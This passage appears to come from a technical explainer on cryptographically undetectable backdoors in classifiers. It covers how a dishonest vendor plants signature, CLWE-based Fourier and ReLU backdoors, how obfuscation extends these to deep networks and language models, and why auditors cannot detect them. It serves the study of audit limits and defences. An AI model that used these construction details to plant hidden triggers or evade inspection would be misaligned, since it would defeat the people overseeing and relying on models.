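An applicant who has paid for one altered application might try to work out how to make others. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing altered applications does not help with this. The definition compares two attackers who each try to find two inputs that are close together but get different decisions. The first has only the classifier h′. The second can also ask Snoogle to alter any number of applications, but may not reuse the altered inputs it receives. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker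 of the second kind, some efficient attacker of the first kind does just as well, up to a negligible difference.

A definition that required both attackers to fail would be too strict, because the classifier may have natural adversarial examples, which either attacker could find without using the backdoor.

The signature backdoor meets the definition because the first attacker can imitate Snoogle. This attacker generates a pair of keys, puts its own verification key into the classifier, and runs the second attacker's method on that classifier. Whenever the method needs an altered application, the first attacker signs one itself. The pair of inputs the method finds cannot depend on a new valid signature, since that signature would be a forgery, so the pair also works on Snoogle's classifier.

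The signature backdoor has another weakness. If a bank suspects an approved application, it can change a single bit and resubmit it. The change invalidates the signature, so the decision reverts to the original classifier's. The undetectability theorem doesn't cover this because its tester never sees applications altered to trigger the backdoor, as a real bank does. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Snoogle could use error-correcting codes to make the backdoor tolerate small changes.

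### Further training

The bank might try to remove a backdoor by training the classifier further on its own records. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If a slight change in a weight would not affect the error, gradient descent does not change that weight.

This is why most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training. When an application has no valid signature, the signature check outputs zero, and slightly changing any of the check's weights doesn't change that output. The bank has no signed applications to train on, so further training can change the rest of the classifier but leaves the check exactly as Snoogle built it.

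Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the measure of error. The rebuilt network gives the same outputs but has one extra layer and is about three times the size. It contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote of their yes-or-no outputs. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the other two keep the majority the same.

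This construction is artificial, and a bank would easily notice it. Further training would have no effect, unlike with an ordinary network, and anyone reading the weights would see three identical copies. The construction also protects only against changes to one weight at a time, which is what gradient descent measures, so random noise added to all the weights could disrupt two copies at once. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that further training removes backdoors.

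### Random Fourier features

A bank that specifies the training method and reads the weights is harder to deceive. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Snoogle can still do it if the method is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is an application written as d numbers. For each feature i, the procedure draws a list gᵢ of d random weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1. The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the application's numbers, each multiplied by its corresponding weight. The cosine turns this total into a value between −1 and 1. Training then chooses only the output weights wᵢ and leaves the random numbers unchanged. The decision is the sign (sgn) of the final sum.

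Snoogle follows this procedure exactly, on the bank's own data, except that it draws the lists gᵢ from a different distribution. That distribution comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d Gaussian numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is random and unrelated to y, or

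z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is now a large multiplier (at least 2√d), e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which.

Anyone who knows s can do this easily by computing the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ and comparing it with z, but the task appears infeasible without s. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on the assumption that no such algorithm exists.

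To build its classifier, Snoogle in effect keeps only the lists y for which z is close to one half. These lists fall into thin parallel layers along the secret direction, which is why the distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". They follow the usual bell curve in every direction perpendicular to the secret one.

With d = 100, the layers are 0.05 apart and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, so about 80 layers lie within two standard deviations of the centre. The average and spread along the secret direction are almost the same as for honest lists. Along a direction only three degrees away from the secret one, the layers blur into a smooth curve. A randomly chosen direction in 100 dimensions has less than one chance in 10¹²⁰ of being that close.

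### How the hidden direction flips every decision

The backdoor key is the vector γs, and Activate adds it to the application, giving x′ = x + γs. Because of how Snoogle chose the lists, ⟨gᵢ, γs⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half for every feature. Increasing t by a whole number plus one half reverses the sign of cos(2πt).

Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 for one feature. The feature's value is then cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If adding the key increases the total by 7.5, the value becomes cos(2π × 7.6), or about −0.81. For another feature, the total might change by −3.5 or 12.5, but the sign of the value still flips. When every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever output weights were learned in training, and a rejected application becomes an approved one.

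The increases are not exactly half-integers, so the new sum differs slightly from the negative of the old one. If each increase is within τ of a half-integer, the difference is at most on the order of τ√m for m features. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no application's sum is too close to zero, and Snoogle can make τ small enough for the decision to flip.

Snoogle can also limit the number of entries that change by hiding the layers in a few randomly chosen entries and drawing all the other weights honestly. With a million entries, the key could involve only 100 of them and have a length of 20, while natural adversarial examples can require a distance on the order of 1,000. But the 100 entries typically move by one or two units each, so the change is inconspicuous only if those entries normally vary much more than that. The key's secrecy also depends on a CLWE problem with only 100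 dimensions.

The proof of undetectability shows that an auditor who could recognise tampered classifiers would also make it possible to tell Gaussian lists from pancakes, which is assumed to be infeasible. Someone with a batch of lists of unknown origin could run the rest of the training procedure on them and give the resulting classifier to the auditor, whose answer would reveal which kind they were. The honest and tampered procedures differ only in the source of the lists, so the proof holds for any training data and any efficient way of choosing the output weights, including methods meant to prevent adversarial examples.

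Snoogle could truthfully prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, even if it had planted a backdoor. The bank would also need to certify the randomness, for example by supplying the random numbers itself.

### The backdoor in ordinary code

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main test had 64 inputs, ten of which carried the key, and 1,200 features. The tampered classifier was 68.8% accurate and an untampered one was 68.4% accurate. Six checks, three on the weights and three on the outputs, found no significant difference between the two.

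With the initial settings, the key flipped only 87% of decisions. The quantity τ√m should have been small but was about 3.5, so the increases were not close enough to half-integers. Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered τ√m to 0.035, and the key then flipped 99.9% of decisions.

Collins and colleagues used general-purpose statistical tests, and they note that nobody has shown CLWE to be hard at these sizes. A search designed for this backdoor might well succeed with only 64 inputs. A random false key also flipped about 49% of decisions, close to chance, so changes of this kind can disrupt the classifier without the real key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make a related criticism, that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

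### The random ReLU variant

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second white-box backdoor, which they call preliminary. The network again has one hidden layer with random weights, but each feature is now a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which equals ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier approves an application if the average of the features exceeds a threshold.

Snoogle draws the lists gᵢ from a distribution that varies more than usual along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the d inputs. Adding a multiple of that direction to an application makes ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ vary more from feature to feature. Because a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, greater variation raises the average. For Gaussian values with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. A large enough addition raises the average above the threshold.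 This backdoor can only turn rejections into approvals, which is the only change Snoogle's customers want.

Sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, is the task of finding a direction of high variance that involves only a few variables. If the secret direction involves fewer than about √d inputs, detecting it is at least as hard as the planted clique problem. That problem is to distinguish a graph in which each pair of points has an even chance of being joined from one in which every pair within a secret group has also been joined.

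A random graph with a million dots almost certainly has no fully joined group of more than about 40, so a search with unlimited computing power would expose a planted group of 200. Known efficient methods can find a planted group only if it has about 1,000 dots, the square root of a million. Because a fully joined group is the densest possible cluster, this problem is closely related to the one whose difficulty protects a dishonest seller of CDOs from detection.

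The ReLU construction is less convincing as a threat. If all applications have length 1, an honest network of this kind gives them all almost the same average, about 0.4, so it barely classifies them. A large addition in any direction also raises the average. Suppose Snoogle doubles the variance along the secret direction and adds three units in that direction to an application. The average rises to about 1.74, but the same addition would raise it to about 1.26 in an honest network, so the application would pass a threshold of 1 either way.

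### What an audit can still establish

Random testing measures average accuracy as reliably on these classifiers as on honestly trained ones, but it measures only that. Checks on the weights also miss the backdoors. Earlier researchers had found some backdoors with spectral tests, which look for directions in which a network's internal values vary unusually. The Fourier backdoor leaves the variance along the secret direction almost normal. The ReLU backdoor increases this variance, but when there are about as many features as inputs, other directions vary as much by chance.

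Any efficient test that detected the backdoor, even a sophisticated one, would break the underlying hardness assumption. For the Fourier backdoor, some evidence of undetectability doesn't depend on lattices. Other researchers had already shown that, for closely related problems, methods based only on averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort.

The proofs also limit what an auditor can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose that Train only produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and that an auditor has an efficient procedure that reads a classifier and correctly determines whether it has any. The procedure would accept every honest classifier and reject every backdoored one, so it would detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no such procedure exists for a training method that has an undetectable backdoor.

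A more cautious auditor, who sometimes refuses to certify a good classifier, runs into the same problem. If the auditor never certifies a tampered classifier, the chance of certifying an honest one must be negligible, because otherwise approval rates would distinguish the two. Honest developers who use such a method therefore can't get a certificate from inspection alone. An auditor would need evidence about how the developer made the classifier, including the source of its random numbers, or have to change how the bank runs it, for example by averaging its outputs over slightly altered inputs.

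Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their theorems support this for every classifier only when the auditor has black-box access. For auditors with white-box access, the theorems cover only particular training methods. In *Backdoors in ML*, a set of notes from an MIT lecture, Alam and Saalmann (2026) still say that backdoors undetectable with white-box access can be planted only in a limited class of models.

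### One use gives the Fourier backdoor away

The Fourier backdoor adds the same vector to every application. A customer can subtract the original application from the altered one to obtain the key, then sell the service to others. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps its applications might notice the same change in many of them, even without an original.

If the bank obtains one application in both versions, it can also prove that someone tampered with the random numbers. It only has to calculate ⟨gᵢ, γs⟩ for each feature. In an honest classifier, the fractional parts of these values would be spread between 0 and 1, but here all 1,200 would be close to one half. By contrast, a buyer of CDOs may be unable to find the planted cluster even after every loan has been repaid or has defaulted.

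Snoogle thus has to choose between a signature backdoor, which customers can't copy but an auditor may find in the weights, and a Fourier backdoor, which an auditor can't find but any customer can copy. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor with both advantages.

### Simple networks

Both white-box constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which could erase a pattern in the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues don't know whether their white-box backdoors survive further gradient descent, and Collins and colleagues did not test this.

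The proofs also require a known distribution of honest weights. Here the training method prescribes a Gaussian. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of weights in a fully trained network, which makes it harder even to state what a tampered network would have to resemble. Some later constructions deal with this by tampering only with a random first layer, and others by using much stronger cryptographic tools.

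## Later proofs for deeper networks, and the assumptions they rest on

Natural adversarial examples might make a backdoor redundant. If any applicant can find such an example, the key that Snoogle sells is worth little, and the bank is hardly worse off for buying a tampered classifier. The 2022 theorems compare a tampered classifier with an honest one, so they don't show whether a customer with the key has an advantage over a capable outsider without it.

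### How much a key adds

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key's advantage with a ratio called backdoor strength. For a backdoor that flips decisions, this is the size of the smallest input change an efficient outsider can use to flip a decision, divided by the size of the change needed with the key. The outsider may study the complete model. The key gives its holder an advantage only if the strength is greater than 1.

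The Fourier backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues. Each feature of that classifier is the cosine of a random weighted sum. If an outsider moves an application by half a unit in a random direction, each sum typically changes by about half a turn of the cosine, and by a different amount for each feature. The new features are then almost unrelated to the old ones, so the decision flips about half the time. Within a few random attempts, the outsider will almost certainly find a change of length 0.5 that flips it. A key that involves 100 inputs has length 20, so by this rough calculation its strength is at most about 0.5/20, or 0.025.

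The bank's classifier was therefore fragile before anyone planted a backdoor. But the definition of strength assumes that an outsider can test changes on the model, which a loan applicant usually can't do. Snoogle's key works on almost any application on the first try, so even a weak key could attract customers.

The signature backdoor can be much stronger. If the original classifier has no natural adversarial examples, only someone with the signing key can flip a decision with a small change to the input. But this backdoor is proven undetectable only to auditors with black-box access. Later researchers looked for strong backdoors in networks with many layers that stay undetectable even to auditors with white-box access.

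### Scrambling the whole network

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, keep the hidden check but obfuscate the network around it, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs, but cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program.

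Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that if two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. For example, if one program computes (a + b)² and the other computes a² + 2ab + b², no efficient algorithm can tell from the obfuscated code which formula the programmer wrote.

A clean network and a backdoored one give different outputs on some inputs, so this definition doesn't directly apply to them. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a longer random-looking string, closes the gap in two steps:

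1. The developer adds a check to a clean network. The check runs the generator on 128 bits of the input and compares the 256-bit result with a stored string r. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a truly random r is almost certainly not one of them. The check then never succeeds, and the network behaves exactly like the clean one. Once obfuscated, the two are indistinguishable.
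2. The developer replaces r with the generator's output on a secret seed s. No efficient test can tell this string from a random one. But the check now succeeds on any input that contains s, so s is a backdoor key.

To tell the final network from the clean one, an auditor would have to notice one of these two changes, which would mean breaking either the obfuscation or the generator. The argument works for any program, so it covers networks of any depth. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, to extend the argument to language models.

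An obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary one, so an auditor could reject every obfuscated network unless honest developers obfuscated their models too. Honest developers might do this to protect trade secrets, for example. But Bogdanov and colleagues consider these honest models contrived and describe the method as far from practical. For now, a buyer can refuse obfuscated models and lose very little.

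### Planting a cancellation in the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues do not need obfuscation, but their key makes an unusually large change to the input while leaving the output almost the same. Two different inputs with nearly equal outputs are called a colliding pair. Snoogle's customers want the opposite, a small change to an application that greatly changes the classifier's output.

Such pairs matter for models that turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A security system might treat two images as a match if their embeddings are close. Someone with the key could submit a visibly different image that still matches, but they couldn't choose how it differs, because the difference always follows the same random pattern.

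The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, which its holder adds to the input x. For a model M, the strength is now

(smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that an efficient outsider can find) / (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ for any x),

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance and x′ must differ from x. The construction works for networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table A of random Gaussian weights, with m rows and n columns, and training never changes these weights. Since m is smaller than n, the layer compresses the input. Such layers are useful because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs.
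- The remaining layers, taken together, neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. Training can otherwise shape them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

If inputs could be fractions, an outsider could easily find collisions by solving m equations in n unknowns. If later layers could shrink differences, an outsider might find collisions there.

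The limit on shrinking also rules out a final yes-or-no decision, because with only two possible outputs, anyone can find two very different applications that both get approved. The MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann nevertheless define backdoors in yes-or-no classifiers by the ability to find distant inputs with the same output, which anyone can do without a backdoor.

To plant the key, the developer chooses z by flipping n coins, then builds each row of A so that adding the weights where z is +1 and subtracting those where z is −1 gives almost zero. Suppose z is (+1, −1, −1, +1) and an honest row is (0.9, −0.4, 1.3, 0.2). The total is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.2. The developer lowers each weight by 0.05 where z is +1 and raises it by 0.05 where z is −1. The row becomes (0.85, −0.35, 1.35, 0.15), and the total is zero.

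With 784 weights in each row, the typical adjustment is 1/√784, or about 0.036, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. The developer adjusts all m rows using the same z, so that each row's product with z is a tiny random number instead of exactly zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and Az is tiny, the first layer gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and the later layers can't increase the difference much.

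An outsider has to find a list of small whole numbers that, used as weights, bring the sum of every row close to zero. With a single row and weights of ±1, this means splitting the row's numbers into two groups with almost equal totals. An efficient method for many rows would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

### Why unlimited computing power barely helps

An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible z and find one that nearly cancels all the rows, but this wouldn't distinguish a tampered layer from an honest one, which almost certainly has such lists too. A random z makes one row's total at most a small fraction κ of its usual size with probability about κ, and does so for all m rows with probability about κᵐ. Since there are 2ⁿ possible lists, the expected number that work is about 2ⁿκᵐ, which is at least 1 if κ is at least 2^(−n/m).

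A developer who sets κ near this limit therefore plants a flaw that the layer would have had anyway, and gains only the knowledge of where it is. By contrast, an honest portfolio almost never contains the dense cluster that a dishonest bank plants, so an exhaustive search would expose the bank.

Planted layers differ slightly from honest ones. Because the developer chooses z first, a layer with twice as many working lists is twice as likely to appear. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of working lists varies little from layer to layer. Therefore no test, however much computing power it uses, has an advantage greater than about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The rest of the training is the same, so the limit also applies to the finished model.

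Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable because this limit approaches zero as the layer compresses more. But the limit is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test nearly reaches it. The auditor sums the squares of all the weights in the first layer. This sum averages mn for an honest layer and about mn − m for a planted one, because planting removes nearly all of each row's variation in one direction. The sum's standard deviation is √(2mn), so the two averages are √(m/(2n)) standard deviations apart.

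The strength of the key grows much faster than the risk of detection falls. The strength is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the distortion of the later layers. Distortion is the ratio of the most to the least that those layers can stretch the difference between two of their inputs.

### What the theorem promises at real sizes

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. The network's first layer compressed each picture to 256 numbers. The tampered network was about 89% accurate. For one picture of an ankle boot, adding the key changed the embedding much less than replacing the picture with another ankle boot did. In small tests, the strength of the backdoor was about 10⁹.

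The theorem guarantees very little for a layer of this size, because the limit on a detector's advantage is about √(256/784), or 0.57, even before constant and logarithmic factors are included. The table compares this layer with two larger ones. Its values for the limit and the strength are calculated without those factors and on the assumption that the later layers add no distortion.

| First layer (m × n) | Limit on any test, √(m/n) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | Guaranteed strength | Models needed to detect planting |
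|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 784 | 0.57 | 16% | below 1 | about 70 |
| 250 × 10,000 | 0.16 | 4.5% | 7 × 10⁸ | about 870 |
| 1,000 × 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.9% | 3 × 10²⁹⁶ | about 22,000 |

For the clothing network, an auditor using the sum of squares would guess correctly 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. The guaranteed strength is below 1 because 2^(784/256) is only about 8. A developer can increase the strength of such a layer by making the cancellation more exact. But honest layers of that size would then contain no comparable lists, so the proof of statistical closeness would no longer apply.

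The guarantee also weakens as networks get deeper. Bogdanov and colleagues allow a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor, often 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. Each layer can then add a distortion of 100. For the 250 × 10,000 layer, the guaranteed strength falls to about 7 in a network with four layers and below 1 with five. The largest layer in the table could support a network with well over a hundred layers.

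The last column of the table gives the number of models an auditor needs from one vendor to detect the tampering, if each model has a new first layer and a new key. When the auditor adds up the sums of squares from k models, the expected shortfall grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only as √k, so on the order of n/m models are enough. The table's figures are about 22 times n/m, which gives a 5% chance each of accusing an honest vendor and of missing a dishonest one.

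A vendor could avoid this by using the same first layer in every model. It could also defeat the sum-of-squares test by multiplying every weight by 1 + 1/(2n), an increase of 0.06% for a row of 784 weights. This restores the average and barely affects the key. A different test might still work, but a buyer who supplies the first layer's random weights doesn't need one.

As with the Fourier backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key. The key is also evidence against the developer, since nobody could feasibly have found it in an honest layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could put this to benign use by planting a key to prove later that it made the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs, z and a list of zeros.

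### What happens if an assumption fails

All of these constructions depend on unproved assumptions, but an auditor would not gain the same thing from the failure of each one.

| Planted flaw | Hardness assumption | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | One-way functions exist | Testers may find inputs that trigger it |
| Fourier backdoor | CLWE, based on worst-case lattice problems | Auditors may detect it in the weights |
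| ReLU backdoor | Sparse PCA, based on planted clique | Auditors may detect it in the weights |
| Backdoor in an obfuscated network | Secure obfuscation and pseudorandom generators | Auditors may detect it in the weights |
| Cancellation in the first layer | Worst-case lattice problems | Outsiders may find collisions too, but nobody gets a better detector |
| Lemons packed into CDOs | Planted dense subgraph | Buyers may detect the packing |

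The planted cancellation is the exception, because its undetectability needs no assumption. Only its strength depends on lattice problems being hard. If they turned out to be easy, an auditor still couldn't tell who had planted a key, but the key would no longer give its holder any special power.

### The November attack on lattices

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Whether it threatens these backdoors depends on which lattices it can attack.

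The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, identified them as module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Each point in such a lattice consists of k blocks of n integers, where n is a power of two. If every block shifts by one place, and the number pushed off the end returns at the front with its sign reversed, the result is another point in the lattice. The attack exploits this kind of algebraic structure.

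For a fixed number of blocks, the running time is n^O(log n), called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows slowly with n. The attack covers some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. These are structured forms of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly incorrect linear equations.

The attack is far from practical. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that it becomes useful only for extremely large n, whereas standard systems use 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards. On December 3, NIST (2026), the agency that issues those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

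Neither CIRG nor NIST mentions CLWE, but the attack as CIRG describes it doesn't apply to CLWE, because the secret direction is arbitrary and there are no repeating blocks to exploit. CLWE's hardness proof also covers every lattice, including the hardest, so a fast method for one special family doesn't contradict the hardness assumption. For the same reasons, the attack doesn't affect the strength of the planted cancellation.

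If anything, the November results support these assumptions. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG says other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured lattice cryptography.

Some cryptographers had distrusted structured lattices for years. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that no expert would still base security on ideal lattices, which correspond to a single block, although the best-known hardness proof for Ring-LWE starts from them. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. Extending it to unstructured lattices would be a much larger step, because they lack the symmetry it uses.

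### Signatures, obfuscation and planted graphs

The signature backdoor rests on the safest assumption, because it works with any secure signature scheme. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat from the discoveries the agencies announced on December 2. If those discoveries did break one signature scheme, classifiers already delivered with that scheme would still use it, so a patient auditor might eventually find inputs that trigger their backdoors.

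Obfuscation is more vulnerable because its leading constructions, published since 2021, combine several assumptions, and their security proofs fail if any one of them is false. One of them concerns groups built from elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. Outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries announced in December affect elliptic curves.

There is less evidence that the graph problems are hard than that the lattice problems are. Nobody has shown that an efficient method for planted clique, or for the planted dense subgraph problem, would also solve a standard problem in the worst case. The evidence for their hardness is that many known techniques fail to solve them efficiently. The dense subgraph assumption is less standard than the planted clique assumption, but none of the neural-network backdoors depends on it.

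Planted clique is also easier than it may seem at moderate sizes. A group of 200 among a million dots is too small for the known efficient methods to find directly, but a searcher can guess five members and keep only the dots joined to all five. If the guess is right, only about 31,000 dots remain, and a group of nearly 200 is then large enough to find. A random guess is right about once in 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts. That is a lot of work, but far less than the 2¹²⁸ attempts (about 3 × 10³⁸) that cryptographers usually require, so a developer who relies on planted clique being hard needs large networks.

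### Hypotheses that fell in October

In October 2026, AI systems refuted several long-standing beliefs about hard problems. Researchers had believed that the time needed to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) grows essentially as n², and that the time needed to find the shortest route between every two points in a network (all-pairs shortest paths) grows essentially as n³. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

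These hypotheses differ from cryptographic assumptions because both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, and only the exact exponent was in dispute. With a million numbers, reducing the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the work, ignoring constant factors. A cryptographic assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so an improvement of this size to an exponential-time attack would not refute it.

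The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), roughly the conjecture that any algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula has a solution must take exponential time, is closer to cryptography. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

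The refutation also led to new attacks on LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction. For an instance that needs N connections in the algorithm's internal network, the exponent of the running time falls from about N to about N/√(log N). At a million connections, that divides the exponent by about 4, again ignoring constants. The derivation also extends to unstructured LWE, but the method helps only at astronomical sizes.

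None of the backdoors above relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The proofs for the Fourier backdoor and for a planted cancellation with many rows assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying lattice problems, and the new attack's running time of 2^(N/√(log N)) is far from polynomial. For a first layer with only one row, Bogdanov and colleagues need the stronger assumption that even 2^(N^c) steps are too few for some constant c above zero. The new attack is also compatible with this assumption, because N/√(log N) eventually exceeds N^c for every c below 1.

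## Proofs about checking a model and cleaning it without finding the flaw

Some questions about neural networks are hard to answer even when the developer has hidden nothing. But a buyer can sometimes make a tampered model safe without learning whether anyone tampered with it.

### Verifying a network

Formal verification means proving that a model has some property on every input in a given range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One verified property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

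These networks are built from ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the remaining arithmetic is linear, and a standard method can quickly find any input that breaks the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. An input that breaks a property is easy to check once found, but a method that could always decide efficiently whether such an input exists would also give an efficient way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

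The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "A or B or not C", and let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Inputs can also be fractions, so a second term is needed to rule those out. For a between 0 and 1, a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A network can add up these terms for every condition and variable. Its output is then zero only on an input that solves the puzzle, so proving that the output is always positive means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

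This worst-case result rules out a method that is fast on every network (unless P = NP), but any particular network may be easy. The Reluplex algorithm avoids trying every pattern. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent, fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of 45 prototype aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

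A hostile developer can deliberately make a network hard to verify. For example, a classifier might have some property until Snoogle, the dishonest contractor, adds a signature backdoor. A verifier would then have to forge a signature to find an input that breaks the property.

Verification also requires an exact property, such as "no small change flips the decision on this application", with "small" defined. The same property can be stated for every application, but it is then false for almost every useful classifier, because some applications lie close to the boundary between approval and rejection.

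The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls Reluplex promising for larger networks but notes that its running time can grow exponentially. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for the convolutional networks often used on images, still cites the aircraft networks, which are far smaller than models with billions of weights, as a sign of the technique's potential for real-world use.

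### Auditing fairness across many groups

Fairness audits can also be computationally hard. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. An auditor who checks race and gender separately will find nothing wrong, although the classifier rejects every black woman.

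Let α be a group's share of the population and β be the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Kearns and colleagues call a classifier fair if αβ is below a chosen limit for every group in some large family. For black women in the example, α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, so αβ is 0.125.

Checking one group is easy, but with 30 yes-or-no attributes there are 3³⁰ groups, or about 200 trillion, since each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored. A sample in the thousands can be enough for reasonable estimates for all of these groups at once. The obstacle is the computation needed to find the group with the largest violation.

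Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than guessing. An unfairly treated group provides such a rule. If the classifier accepts half of all applicants, the rule "reject this group and accept everyone else" predicts its decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2αβ. For black women, the accuracy is 75%, because the rule is wrong only about white men.

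This learning problem is hard in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. But learning methods such as regression often work well on real data despite similar hardness results. The equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on an auditor's data also solves the auditing problem on that data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit and train classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

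If such a method finds an unfairly treated group, the auditor can confirm the result by counting, but a method that finds none may have missed one. A developer who wants to discriminate could look for a group that the usual methods are bad at finding.

### Correcting answers without finding the errors

A buyer who can't find the errors in a model may still be able to avoid them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. P is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random.

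To add x and y, the buyer draws a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results. Since u cancels out, the answer is x + y if all three calls are right, which happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The buyer repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. The chance that most of the answers are wrong is about 1% with 101 repetitions and less than one in a trillion with 1,001.

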